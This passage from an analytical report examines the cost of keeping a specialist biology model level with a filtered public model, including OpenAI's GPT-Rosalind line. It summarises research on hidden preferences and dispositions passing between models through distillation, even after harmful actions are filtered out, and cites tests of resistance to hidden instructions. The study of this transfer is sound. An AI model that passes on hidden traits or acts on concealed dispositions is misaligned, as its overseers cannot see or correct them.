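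In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much the two models need to have in common. They used small models that differed in their random initial weights, training data order, or both. The table shows how many students ended with a stronger preference than any student in a control group, and the typical increase in those students' probability of naming the animal.

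| Teacher and student (160 million parameters) | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

In a second model family, with a billion parameters, the median increase was 9.6 points between copies of one model and 2.1 points between models that had the same initial weights but were trained on different text. A duplicate run that starts from the public model's random weights roughly matches the second case. A late branch is closer to a copy, and the similarity that makes its weight differences easy to transfer would also make it more likely to pass on hidden traits.

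Some researchers doubt that the effect is robust. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adapters and found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when those instructions matched the ones from training, but in 12.9 per cent when the developer's instructions were blank. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights, and between different model families, but in models far smaller than those Nief and colleagues used. The strongest results Tang and colleagues got between different models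 often required so much training that the student's general language ability suffered.

On-policy distillation looks riskier. Tang and colleagues found that hidden preferences did not transfer consistently better between copies of the same model, so training the second model independently would offer no protection. The student is trained on the teacher's probabilities, including those for words that never appear in the text. Teachers with a hidden preference for an animal ranked words related to it among the ten most likely more than a hundred times as often as an ordinary model did. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the comparison between teacher and student, transfer fell sharply but did not always stop. By analogy, a specialist teacher might rank the name of a dangerous reagent highly while scoring a harmless sentence about laboratory work. A developer can avoid this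 by training the public model only on the specialist's filtered text, not on its probabilities.

None of these experiments tests whether detailed knowledge can pass through unrelated data. An animal preference is simple enough that Nief and colleagues could reproduce most of it with a single direction of change in the weights, whereas a laboratory protocol consists of many separate facts. Numbers therefore seem unlikely to carry hidden virology knowledge, and dangerous text that slips past the filter is the more serious concern.

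A specialist model learns to answer questions that the public one should refuse, and a student trained on its outputs might acquire that disposition. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) finds that a disposition can pass from the model that generates training data to the agents trained on it, even after every harmful action is removed from the data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to detect and block hidden traits without knowing in advance what they are, and tests it on one 7-billion-parameter model. The method assumes that a trait appears consistently across tasks, which may not be true of a willingness to answer only virology questions.

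### Refusals depend on what a model knows

The two models need different rules about what to refuse. Even if they were trained on the same refusal examples, they would not behave alike, because a model's knowledge affects what it learns from those examples.

Rathi and Radford demonstrated this with their 1.8-billion-parameter models, which differed only in how the filter had treated medical text. They trained each model to decline health questions in one sentence and to answer ordinary requests normally, then tested it on new questions of both kinds. They repeated the training with three random seeds. The model whose filter had replaced medical tokens with placeholders refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while still answering ordinary requests. The model whose filter had only skipped the updates for medical tokens refused health questions slightly less often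 than the unfiltered one. The model whose filter had removed whole documents learned the rule poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

In contrast, earlier work by Longpre and colleagues in 2024 and Li and colleagues in 2025 found that training on less toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity, which made it harder to train them to respond to it properly. Rathi and Radford argue that the two sets of results are compatible. Abusive writing consists mostly of ordinary words, so a model must have seen them used abusively to recognise the abuse. Medical writing is full of terms that a filtered model has rarely or never been trained to predict, so to refuse medical questions it only has to detect unfamiliar words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that filtering seems to work better on broad subjects than on narrow behaviours.

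However, unfamiliarity is a crude signal. Rathi and Radford tested whether their smallest models represented neurology papers differently from infectious disease papers. The models trained with token filtering were much worse at telling the two apart than the unfiltered model, though they could still distinguish medicine from other subjects. A public model may therefore be able to refuse all questions about a withheld field, but not to refuse only the dangerous ones and answer the harmless ones.

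Without good refusal training, the filtered model may invent answers. When asked whether lung cancer can be cured, the model with placeholder filtering recommended "regular lung cleaning". A specialist model, by contrast, can recognise fine distinctions within virology. Its refusal training has to use them, because its users need answers to most dangerous-sounding questions but not to the most dangerous ones. The developer therefore has to write separate refusal examples for each model and check the results separately.

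### Refusals that change after release

Refusal behaviour can also change without any retraining. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tracks it with BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts in three tiers, written by experts with doctoral-level knowledge. SecureBio thinks the first tier, which covers the most dangerous topics, should be restricted. Verified researchers should have access to the second, which covers potentially risky research, and everyone should get answers to the third, which covers ordinary and borderline biology. By that standard, a public model should refuse the first two tiers and a specialist model only the first.

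In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 per cent of the ordinary and borderline prompts on 29 October 2026 and 56.7 per cent a week later. It still refused about 99 per cent of the hazardous ones. xAI's Grok 4.7 also became more permissive, but mainly with hazardous prompts. It refused 88.5 per cent of those in early October and about 80 per cent in early November, and it answered slightly more of the ordinary and borderline ones over the same period. Most other models in the programme stayed steady.

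SecureBio traced both changes to blocks that the provider's system imposes around the model, so the weights may not have changed. In an earlier comparison, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had gone from refusing 46 per cent of hazardous prompts to 74 per cent, and almost all of the later refusals came from such blocks.

These blocks can distort a comparison between the public and specialist models. In late October, a specialist model with the same weights as Opus 5.5 but fewer blocks would have looked much better at everyday biology. A week later, much of that advantage would have disappeared, although neither model's weights had changed. A developer checking for parity should test the models without the blocks as well as the products that users see, and record the date of each test.

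### What the developer has to test twice

The specialist model can differ from the public model in knowledge, refusals and general skills, so it needs its own tests before release. The developer has to check that the public model still lacks the withheld knowledge and that the specialist model has it. The developer should check the public model both before and after post-training, because post-training could undo some of the filter's effect. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that fine-tuning image generators on only safe pictures increased their unsafe output in every case, even when the original training data had been fully filtered. Language models may behave differently.

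The second model also needs its own tests, because a good result for one model doesn't guarantee a good result for its sibling. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports separate results for three sibling models, Sol, Terra and Luna, on many of its tests, including those for resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files and for the quality of health advice. On one test of hidden instructions, Terra scored 0.946, Sol 0.910 and Luna 0.897. On a test of clinical questions, Sol scored 60.5 points, Terra 57.7 and Luna 55.7.

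The computing for such tests costs little compared with a training run. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 chip-hours, measured in Nvidia's older A100s, on automated searches for ways around its safeguards. That is about $1.4 million, even at the $2 an hour assumed for newer chips. Expert testers are harder to duplicate, especially for a specialist model, because they need to know enough virology to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

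Some tests also depend on having many users. To predict how often Sol would break OpenAI's content rules, OpenAI gave it real ChatGPT conversations and had it rewrite the last reply. OpenAI estimated that 8.6 replies per 100,000 would violate its harassment policy. At that rate, a developer needs about 116,000 replies to expect ten violations. The public model's users easily generate that many, but a few thousand vetted scientists might take months to do so, and their employers may not let the developer read the conversations.

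## Keeping the second model current through releases and upgrades

A specialist model that matches the public one at launch will match it only until the next public release. The work needed to catch up depends on what the developer changed.

### What each kind of upgrade requires

Developers improve a public line in four main ways. They pretrain a new base, give the existing base more post-training, distil a large model into a smaller, cheaper one, or improve the software around the model, such as search tools and programs that coordinate agents.

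| Upgrade to the public line | How the specialist line gets it | Cost to the specialist line |
|---|---|---|
| New base | Another duplicate run, or a new late branch | The whole run again, or a few per cent of pretraining plus post-training |
| More post-training on the same base | Added weight differences, distillation or a rerun | Partial for a late branch, often nearly full for a duplicate |
| Smaller distilled model | A separate distillation with the specialist model as teacher | Partial, and the developer can skip it |
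| Better tools | The same software, connected to the other weights | Almost nothing |

A new base model makes the old specialist weights nearly useless as a starting point. But the withheld text, refusal examples and expert tests can be reused, so the second specialist model takes much less human work than the first.

OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 as a flagship and two cheaper models, and many customers send routine work to the cheaper ones. A small model distilled from the filtered flagship would also lack the withheld knowledge, so vetted users would need a small specialist model. If the developer doesn't make one, vetted users can still use the public small model for routine work and pay flagship prices only for questions about the withheld subject.

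Tools are the easiest upgrade to share, since the same search engine or code runner can serve both models. But developers often train a model to use a particular tool, and the specialist model would need that training too.

### How often models and their bases change

Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.1 and then to Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, then GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

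Releases were already frequent before then. According to release dates collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI upgraded its model six times from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026, an average of once every eight weeks. Anthropic's Opus models went from 4.5 to 5 in four steps, about nine weeks apart.

Bases seem to change much less often, though developers seldom announce when they do. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built everything from o1 to the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, which implies that one base lasted well over a year. If whole numbers in Moonshot's version names mark new bases, Kimi K2's lasted from July 2025 to July 2026. The evidence for Claude is weaker. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds no meaningful difference between the training section of the latest system card and earlier ones, which fits an unchanged base but would also fit a new one made in the same way.

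Developers can improve a model a great deal without replacing its base. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Its scale is arbitrary, so a score is informative only in comparison with another model's. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, Epoch AI anchors the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4o scored 128.8 in May 2024. If SemiAnalysis is right that GPT-4o and GPT-5 share a base, OpenAI gained 21 points in the 15 months between them through later training alone.

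Some new versions matter little. Two updates to GPT-4o, in August and November 2024, added a total of 0.6 points. A specialist line could have skipped both with little loss, but one that kept the GPT-4o base and missed the reinforcement learning would have been far out of date by the summer of 2025.

### What a release lag costs

The simplest estimate of how far a specialist line trails multiplies the yearly rate of progress, *g*, by the release lag in years, *L*:

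$$\text{deficit} = g \times L$$

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Models without that training had improved by 6 points a year. The last column of the table shows the results if progress were 1.9 times as fast as the current trend.

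| Release lag | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 27 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Six months | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| One year | 6 | 14 | 27 |

Progress comes in steps rather than continuously, but the average gap is the same. With a release every eight weeks, each release adds about 2.2 points. A specialist line six weeks behind trails by 2.2 points for six of every eight weeks and is level for the other two, so the average gap is 1.6 points.

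According to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release, while the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 169. At 14 points a year, that 5-point gap is about four months of progress. OpenAI closed it within days, with GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tying Fable 5.2 by 17 November.

Users would notice such a gap in some kinds of work and hardly at all in others. Mowshowitz's review, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), finds that for most purposes Fable 5.2 is no better in any way that matters than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. A vetted scientist who asks short questions could therefore tolerate a lag of several months, while one who runs agents on a research problem for days would lose more. Even the leading models fall short on some work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong,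 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's offices, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

The formula assumes that the specialist model started out level with its public counterpart, so any gap left by pretraining or post-training must be added to the estimate. The formula also assumes that a general index fairly measures the work vetted users do outside the withheld subject, and that one developer's models improve as steadily as the best model in the industry.

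The constant rate is the shakiest assumption. A separate Epoch AI analysis, which dates the speed-up to April 2024, gives about 15 points a year, close to the 14 used here. But Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI research inside Anthropic is running about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would, and possibly up to 3 times. Multiplying 14 by 1.9 gives the 27 points in the table. That probably overstates the effect, because faster research doesn't bring more chips, and the 14-point trend may already include some of the speed-up.

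Recent scores are consistent with either view. Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, so the 174 for Fable 5.2 implies a rate of about 27 points a year. However, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a 4 November change in how it calculates the index, which falls between the two scores. The old trend gives 168 for mid-November, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the top of that interval.

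Small lags are also hard to measure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the 90 per cent interval runs from 158.7 to 164.4, much wider than the 1.6-point drop from a six-week lag. A developer would have to run both models on the same tasks many times to tell a lag of that size from noise.

The length of the lag depends partly on whether the developer has enough chips to train both models at once. If it does, the specialist release has to wait only for post-training and tests. If the duplicate has to use the same 100,000 chips after the public model is finished, the example run takes another five and a half months, a loss of 6.4 points. A late branch that repeats 4 per cent of the run would occupy those chips for about a week.

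### Duplicating every base or every second one

A developer could save money by duplicating only every second base. Suppose the public line gets a new base every year, improves by 14 points a year, and has a six-week head start on the specialist line. Each duplicate costs $0.8 billion, as in the earlier example. Rerunning a year of post-training upgrades on it costs another $0.4 billion, an assumed figure since no developer publishes one.

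The table compares these policies over the two years after the first specialist release. "With upgrades" means the specialist model gets every post-training upgrade to its base while the public line uses that base. After that, the developer leaves the specialist model unchanged until the next duplicate.

| Policy | Cost over two years | Average deficit | Largest deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every base, with upgrades | $2.4 billion | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
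| Every base, without upgrades | $1.6 billion | 8.6 points | 15.6 points |
| Every second base, with upgrades | $1.2 billion | 5.1 points | 15.6 points |
| Every second base, without upgrades | $0.8 billion | 15.6 points | 29.6 points |

Duplicating every other base model and keeping the duplicate upgraded costs less than duplicating every base model and never upgrading the duplicates, as long as a year of upgrades costs less than a full training run. It also leaves a smaller average capability deficit. A developer with a limited budget should therefore pay for post-training before a second duplicate.

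The average hides a bad second year. When the public line moves to its new base, the specialist model stops improving, and by the end of that year it is almost 16 points behind. If *B* is the time between new bases, the policy of duplicating every second one with upgrades gives

$$\text{average deficit} = g \times \left(L + \frac{B}{4}\right) \qquad \text{largest deficit} = g \times (L + B)$$

The *B*/4 arises because the specialist model is frozen half the time, and its extra lag grows from zero to *B* during that half. The average deficit falls to 3.4 points with a new base every six months and rises to 6.9 with one every 18 months, which is closer to the reported life of GPT-4o. In the 18-month case, the largest deficit reaches 22.6 points. Skipping a base does the least harm when bases change often. When bases last longer, the developer pays for duplicates less often and so has less reason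 to skip one.

The developer could also keep training the old specialist base after the public line moves to a new one. The tasks and graders it writes for the new public model would still work, and GPT-4o's long period in service suggests that an old base can benefit from a lot of post-training. If the specialist model made half as much progress as the public line during the second year, the average deficit would fall from 5.1 to 3.4 points and the largest from 15.6 to 8.6, but the developer would have to pay for another year of upgrades.

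With a late branch, continued pretraining for each new base costs about $32 million in the earlier example, so a developer has little reason to skip a base. Post-training then becomes the main expense.

### Why catching up gets cheaper while staying level does not

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of a given level of performance fell about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach set scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, answering questions from a doctoral-level science test with 75 per cent accuracy cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year.

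These are prices for running models, so a developer can't just divide the cost of a training run by 13. *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes about a threefold yearly fall in prices to more efficient algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. If training became more efficient at the same threefold rate, and chips became 30 per cent more cost-effective, matching last year's $0.8 billion model would cost about $0.2 billion.

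Keeping the second model level with the flagship, by contrast, gets more expensive each year. At the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports, the successor to a $0.8 billion run costs $3.1 billion, even after chips improve. On these assumptions, duplicating the new flagship costs 15 times as much as training a specialist model to the previous year's standard. The policy table holds the cost of a run constant, so it understates the costs of a developer that duplicates every base model. With the second run at $3.1 billion, that developer would spend $3.9 billion before any upgrades.

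The weakness of the cheaper course is that anyone can get last year's level of capability at low cost. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Larger open models are closer: Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, when the best public model scored 162.5, a gap of about four and a half months at the trend rate. A specialist model further behind than that would be worse for general work than one a laboratory could download, so its users would be paying only for the withheld knowledge.

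An older specialist model may still be worth having. A vetted virologist could use the current public model for code and statistics and send only the virology to the specialist model, either by hand or through an agent that calls both. This works best when the two kinds of work can be done separately, and works badly for tasks such as planning an experiment, which require subject knowledge and general reasoning in the same model.

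### Running a model for few users

A separate set of weights also needs its own chips. If a specialist model had 2.8 trillion parameters, like Kimi K3, and stored each one in 8 bits, the weights alone would take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 H100s. If each working copy ran on 64 chips, to leave room for users' conversations, it would cost $1.1 million a year to rent them at $2 per chip-hour. A developer would want at least one more copy in case of breakdowns.

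A small group of users leaves much of those chips' capacity unused. The chips can serve many users each time they read the weights from memory, but only if enough requests are waiting. Demand also follows working hours. If scientists in one region use the model for 40 hours a week, it is idle for the other 128, so each hour of use costs about four hours of rent. A public model with customers around the world has far fewer quiet periods.

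Switching idle chips off saves little, because most of the cost is hardware the developer has already bought. Epoch AI estimates that servers account for 60 per cent of the lifetime cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre. The developer can save more by loading the public model's weights onto the idle chips overnight. Even without that, $1.1 million a year per copy is small compared with the cost of a duplicate training run, and comes to $110 a year for each of 10,000 users. It would be a serious cost only for a very small programme or one that keeps many copies running.

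Anthropic avoids the problem by serving public and vetted users from the same weights. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the public Fable and the vetted-access Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so an upgrade reaches both on the same day. Both cost $40 per million output tokens, whereas Mythos originally cost $125. If a rival offered vetted users such a low price, a developer with a separate specialist model would find it harder to cover its training costs through a high markup.

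### Laboratories that need an old version

Some users will want to stay on an older model. A laboratory that has validated an analysis with one version may need that exact version to reproduce the result a year later, or to treat every sample in a long study the same way. It therefore pins the version by asking the developer to keep serving it unchanged.

Developers keep changing their models after launch by default. OpenAI notes that it continually revises its models, and that scores for launched models may differ slightly from those it first published. SecureBio's record of Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that fixing the weights isn't enough to keep a model's behavior the same, because changes to the blocks around it can alter its answers within a week. A laboratory that needs repeatable results also has to fix the instructions and filters, or at least get a dated record of every change.

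If the developer released a specialist model every eight weeks and promised to keep each one for two years, it would have 13 versions running at once. Running one 64-chip copy of each would cost about $15 million a year in total. Promising long support for only one release a year would reduce that to two versions and a little over $2 million. The developer could also store old weights and load them by appointment. That would suit a laboratory that needs to repeat an analysis for a day, but not one whose study runs all year.

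These laboratories do not benefit from most of the 13-fold yearly fall in prices. Much of that fall comes from new models that do the same work with less computing. For example, the low-cost GPT-5.6 Luna scored 156.2 in July 2026, about the same as the flagship GPT-5.4 in March. An old set of weights gets cheaper to run only as chips and serving software improve.

Old specialist versions are also a security burden, because each one contains the withheld knowledge. OpenAI keeps running automated attacks on its models after release and adds protections when someone reports a way around the safeguards. A developer that keeps 13 versions has to test each new attack on all of them, and a fix that blocks the attack may change the answers that a laboratory pinned its version to preserve. The developer can limit these changes by fixing the surrounding filters instead of the weights, and can tell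 the laboratory which kinds of question the fixes affect.

Pinning makes the release lag less of a problem. A laboratory that keeps one version for a year has a deficit that grows to 14 points by the end, and a specialist model that arrives six weeks late adds only 1.6 points. For users who pin a version, one well-tested specialist release a year could be more useful than a new one every eight weeks.

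## Whether specialist models have kept pace with general ones

OpenAI has offered a specialist biology model to vetted scientists since April 2026 and has replaced it twice, so there is a record of how far such a model trails the public one. OpenAI makes these models by training a flagship model further, so they are closer to a late branch than to a duplicate run. Other organisations have pretrained separate models for a single field, such as finance or medicine. These are closer to a duplicate run, but most are several years old and were trained with far less compute than the leading general models of their time.

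### The first GPT-Rosalind

On 16 April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine, which turns laboratory findings into treatments. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI designed it to reason better about fields such as biochemistry and genomics. At first, only approved companies and institutions in the United States could use it.

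OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), compares GPT-Rosalind with GPT-5.4, the flagship at the time, but does not name the base model. GPT-Rosalind, which had extra training in the life sciences, beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills such as searching the literature and designing protocols, but had no advantage on the other five. Its largest gain was in planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA. On BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, GPT-Rosalind scored 0.751 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.732, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*.

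OpenAI and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, also tested the model on unpublished RNA sequences. The best of ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th at generating new ones. OpenAI compared these results with 57 earlier human scores but gave no score for GPT-5.4, so it is unclear how much of the skill came from specialising.

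### How Rosalind-5.5 compares with its own base

The second version, released on 3 June, is much better documented. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained the model incrementally from GPT-5.5 on data about beneficial life science. It also trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and relies mainly on vetting users to prevent misuse. The model still refuses malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI left out the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its flagship models.

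The table gives percentage scores for both models and, where OpenAI published them, for GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI describes as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but using more computing power to answer. The first four tests measure useful research skills, and the other six measure abilities that could contribute to serious harm.

| Test | Task | Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
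| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry | 27.5 | 25.1 | – |
| GeneBench | Long genomics analyses | 21.6 | 20.4 | – |
| LifeSciBench | Research tasks from practising scientists | 63.4 | 58.8 | – |
| Labwork Bench | Linking changes in a protocol to results | 63.2 | 55.8 | – |
| ProtocolQA | Fixing errors in published protocols | 36.4 | 37.3 | 36.7 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 53.3 | 44.1 | 49.6 |
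| Biorisk knowledge | Obscure facts about making biological threats | 81.1 | 78.3 | 81.7 |
| Virology troubleshooting | Explaining failed virology experiments | 51.2 | 53.7 | 55.3 |
| Protein binding | Finding the one protein in five that binds | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| DNA design | Designing DNA that regulatory proteins bind | 13.6 | 13.8 | 16.5 |

Rosalind-5.5 gained between 1.2 and 7.4 points on the research tests. Its largest gain on any test was 9.2 points on TroubleshootingBench, or about 14 of the 156 questions. These are modest improvements for a model trained for the field. OpenAI wrote or commissioned the four research tests, and it uses LifeSciBench to guide the development of the series, so that test may favour the specialist.

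OpenAI says virology troubleshooting is the only risk test on which Rosalind-5.5 scored below GPT-5.5. But OpenAI's own figures show that the model also trailed slightly on ProtocolQA and DNA design, by about one question in 108 and one prompt in 550, respectively. The virology gap is larger, at 2.5 points, though the card gives no margins of error. OpenAI explains that it did not train the model specifically on virology or on creating biological threats.

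Rosalind-5.5 refused a virologist's questions less often than the public flagship did, but it had no more knowledge of virology. Restoring withheld knowledge would require training on the kind of text that OpenAI left out of Rosalind's training. The series is therefore good evidence about keeping a specialist model up to date, but not about how well a late branch can learn what a filter removed.

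GPT-5.5 Pro beat the specialist model, Rosalind-5.5, on four of the six risk tests, by margins from 0.3 points on ProtocolQA to 4.1 on virology. GPT-5.5 Pro uses roughly ten times as much computing per answer, so OpenAI expected it to win some of them. Rosalind-5.5 led by 3.7 points on TroubleshootingBench, which relies on practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down. More computing per answer can make up for some missing training, but it seems to help less when a question depends on laboratory experience.

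OpenAI's advertising makes the specialist's lead look larger than the test scores do. The product page, OpenAI's *Rosalind*, gives improvements in performance per token of 53.7 per cent on GeneBench, 19.6 on Labwork Bench, 18.0 on MedChemBench and 4.4 on LifeSciBench. These figures follow from the June scores if one divides each score by the average length of an answer. On GeneBench, for example:

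$$\frac{21.6}{20.4} \times \frac{24{,}270}{16{,}721} \approx 1.06 \times 1.45 \approx 1.54$$

Better answers alone would have raised performance per token by about 6 per cent, so most of the improvement comes from shorter answers. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that the model used 31 per cent fewer tokens. This saves money for a laboratory that pays by the token, but it does not mean the specialist can solve 50 per cent more problems.

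### Parity outside biology is an assertion

OpenAI states that Rosalind-5.5 is comparable to GPT-5.5 outside biology and received the same safety training, and gives this as its reason for publishing no results on abilities outside biology. Comparable performance is plausible, since the models share nearly all of their training and the second stage was probably short. But this claim matters most for parity, and nobody outside OpenAI can check it from the card.

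The card's one small hint about general ability is OpenAI's finding that the model's cybersecurity capabilities were "at or below" those of GPT-5.5. This is consistent with either equality or a slight loss in a skill that depends heavily on coding, and the card gives no scores. OpenAI relied on its earlier assessment of GPT-5.5 for the risk that a model could speed up AI research, reasoning that the extra biology data was unrelated.

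With a late branch, a developer can skip some of the tests by arguing that a short course of biology training left the model's other abilities unchanged. That argument would be harder to make for a duplicate, whose weights come from a separate training run.

The performance of earlier medical models is a reason to publish the results anyway. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven medical language models with the general models they were built from, using medical questions. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, so that neither side was tested with a prompt chosen to suit the other. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models were better in 12.1 per cent of the comparisons, statistically tied in 49.8 per cent and worse in 38.2 per cent. If further training can lower scores in the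 field it was meant to improve, a developer should not assume that scores in other fields are unaffected.

Rosalind-5.5 did better than that record, with clear gains on several tests. OpenAI has far more experience with post-training than the groups behind most of the earlier medical models, and it could mix biology data with the data used to train GPT-5.5.

### How long vetted users waited

The third version of Rosalind followed on 30 October, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). New tests, including predicting which altered virus shells can package DNA and which coronaviruses can enter human cells, replace the protein-binding and DNA-design tests. The research tests no longer include Labwork Bench. These changes make it harder to follow progress from one version to the next. The addendum also has separate sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement,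 which the June card covered in two sentences.

Measuring the release lags requires matching each Rosalind model with a flagship. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March. ConductAtlas, a site that records changes to companies' policy pages, dates the GPT-5.5 card to 23 April. According to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the US government's request. OpenAI released the full card on 9 July. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September.

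| Flagship | Date in 2026 | Rosalind counterpart | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | GPT-Rosalind, 16 April | 42 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | GPT-Rosalind-5.5, 3 June | 41 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | GPT-Rosalind-6, 30 October | 57 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | None by early December | – |

The first row assumes that OpenAI built the April model from GPT-5.4. The last flagship, GPT-6.2, is so recent that a specialist counterpart may not have been released yet. Turner was still working through its biology tests on 21 November (*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

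OpenAI's specialist models have kept up well on average, with a lag of about 47 days, close to the six weeks assumed in the earlier estimates of a specialist line's deficit. That average leaves out GPT-5.6, which had no specialist version, and skipping it put vetted biologists further behind than any of the delays did. The public had a newer model than they did for 113 days, from 9 July to 30 October, and for the last eight weeks of that period the public flagship was two releases ahead. At the trend rate of 14 index points a year, the 133 days between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra amount to about 5 points.

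Between the first Rosalind launch and 5 December, the newest specialist model belonged to the same generation as the newest flagship for about 61 of 233 days. Vetted biologists had an older generation for the remaining time, roughly three quarters of the period, because OpenAI replaces its flagship so often that even a six-week lag covers much of each model's time as the newest. If SemiAnalysis is right that the whole GPT-5 series shares a base model, in the summer they missed a round of post-training, not a new pretraining run.

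OpenAI has not explained why GPT-5.6 has no Rosalind version. It may have seen too little gain over GPT-5.5 to justify another round of training and expert tests, or it may have preferred to wait for GPT-6. Either would be a reasonable way to save money, and a developer maintaining a full second model would have a much stronger incentive to skip updates to it.

### Users who stayed on the older model

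Some vetted users also wait longer for a new model than its launch date suggests. OpenAI now divides access into two tiers, according to its help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Research tier, for frontier biology, includes the versions based on GPT-6 and GPT-5.5. The Discovery tier, for everyday scientific work, stays on Rosalind-5.5 and has stricter monitoring. An organisation in the Discovery tier needs another review before it can move to the Research tier.

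In September, OpenAI wrote that all eligible organisations would keep getting the latest Rosalind models as it released them. Discovery customers are evidently not eligible for the newest one. By 5 December, the flagship their model is based on was seven and a half months old, or nearly 9 points behind a new frontier model at the trend rate.

Discovery users are also the users who need general ability most. OpenAI lists their work as reviewing literature, analysing data, writing scientific code, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. If they want to code with a newer public model, they have to split their work between it and the specialist model.

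Even in the Research tier, OpenAI offers the newest model only to a limited set of organisations. In enterprise workspaces, it is off by default for the first two weeks, and users must wait for an administrator to switch it on. The delay can give a laboratory time to check the model before its staff rely on it. Research customers can also keep using the GPT-5.5 version in existing workflows, which helps those who need to repeat an earlier analysis.

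The help page lists no small, cheap version of Rosalind, so a vetted user with many simple biology questions has no specialist equivalent of OpenAI's smaller public models. OpenAI has meanwhile updated those public models several times, and its list of recent safety documents, *Deployment safety*, includes new cards or addenda for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra.

OpenAI shares tools between its general and specialist models. Everyone can use the life science plugins for Codex, its coding agent, and approved customers can run them with GPT-Rosalind instead of a general model. Joy Jiao, OpenAI's life sciences research lead, told R&D World that Rosalind has deeper knowledge of the field, but that the workflows also run well with GPT-5.5. Improving a plugin therefore helps users of both models on the same day and makes the public model a better substitute for the specialist.

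### The cyber line

OpenAI's security models have followed its flagships more consistently. The first, GPT-5.4-Cyber, came out before GPT-Rosalind launched in April, according to LLM Reference's *GPT-Rosalind Models by OpenAI*. GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber followed, then GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. Unlike the biologists, approved security teams therefore got a version of GPT-5.6.

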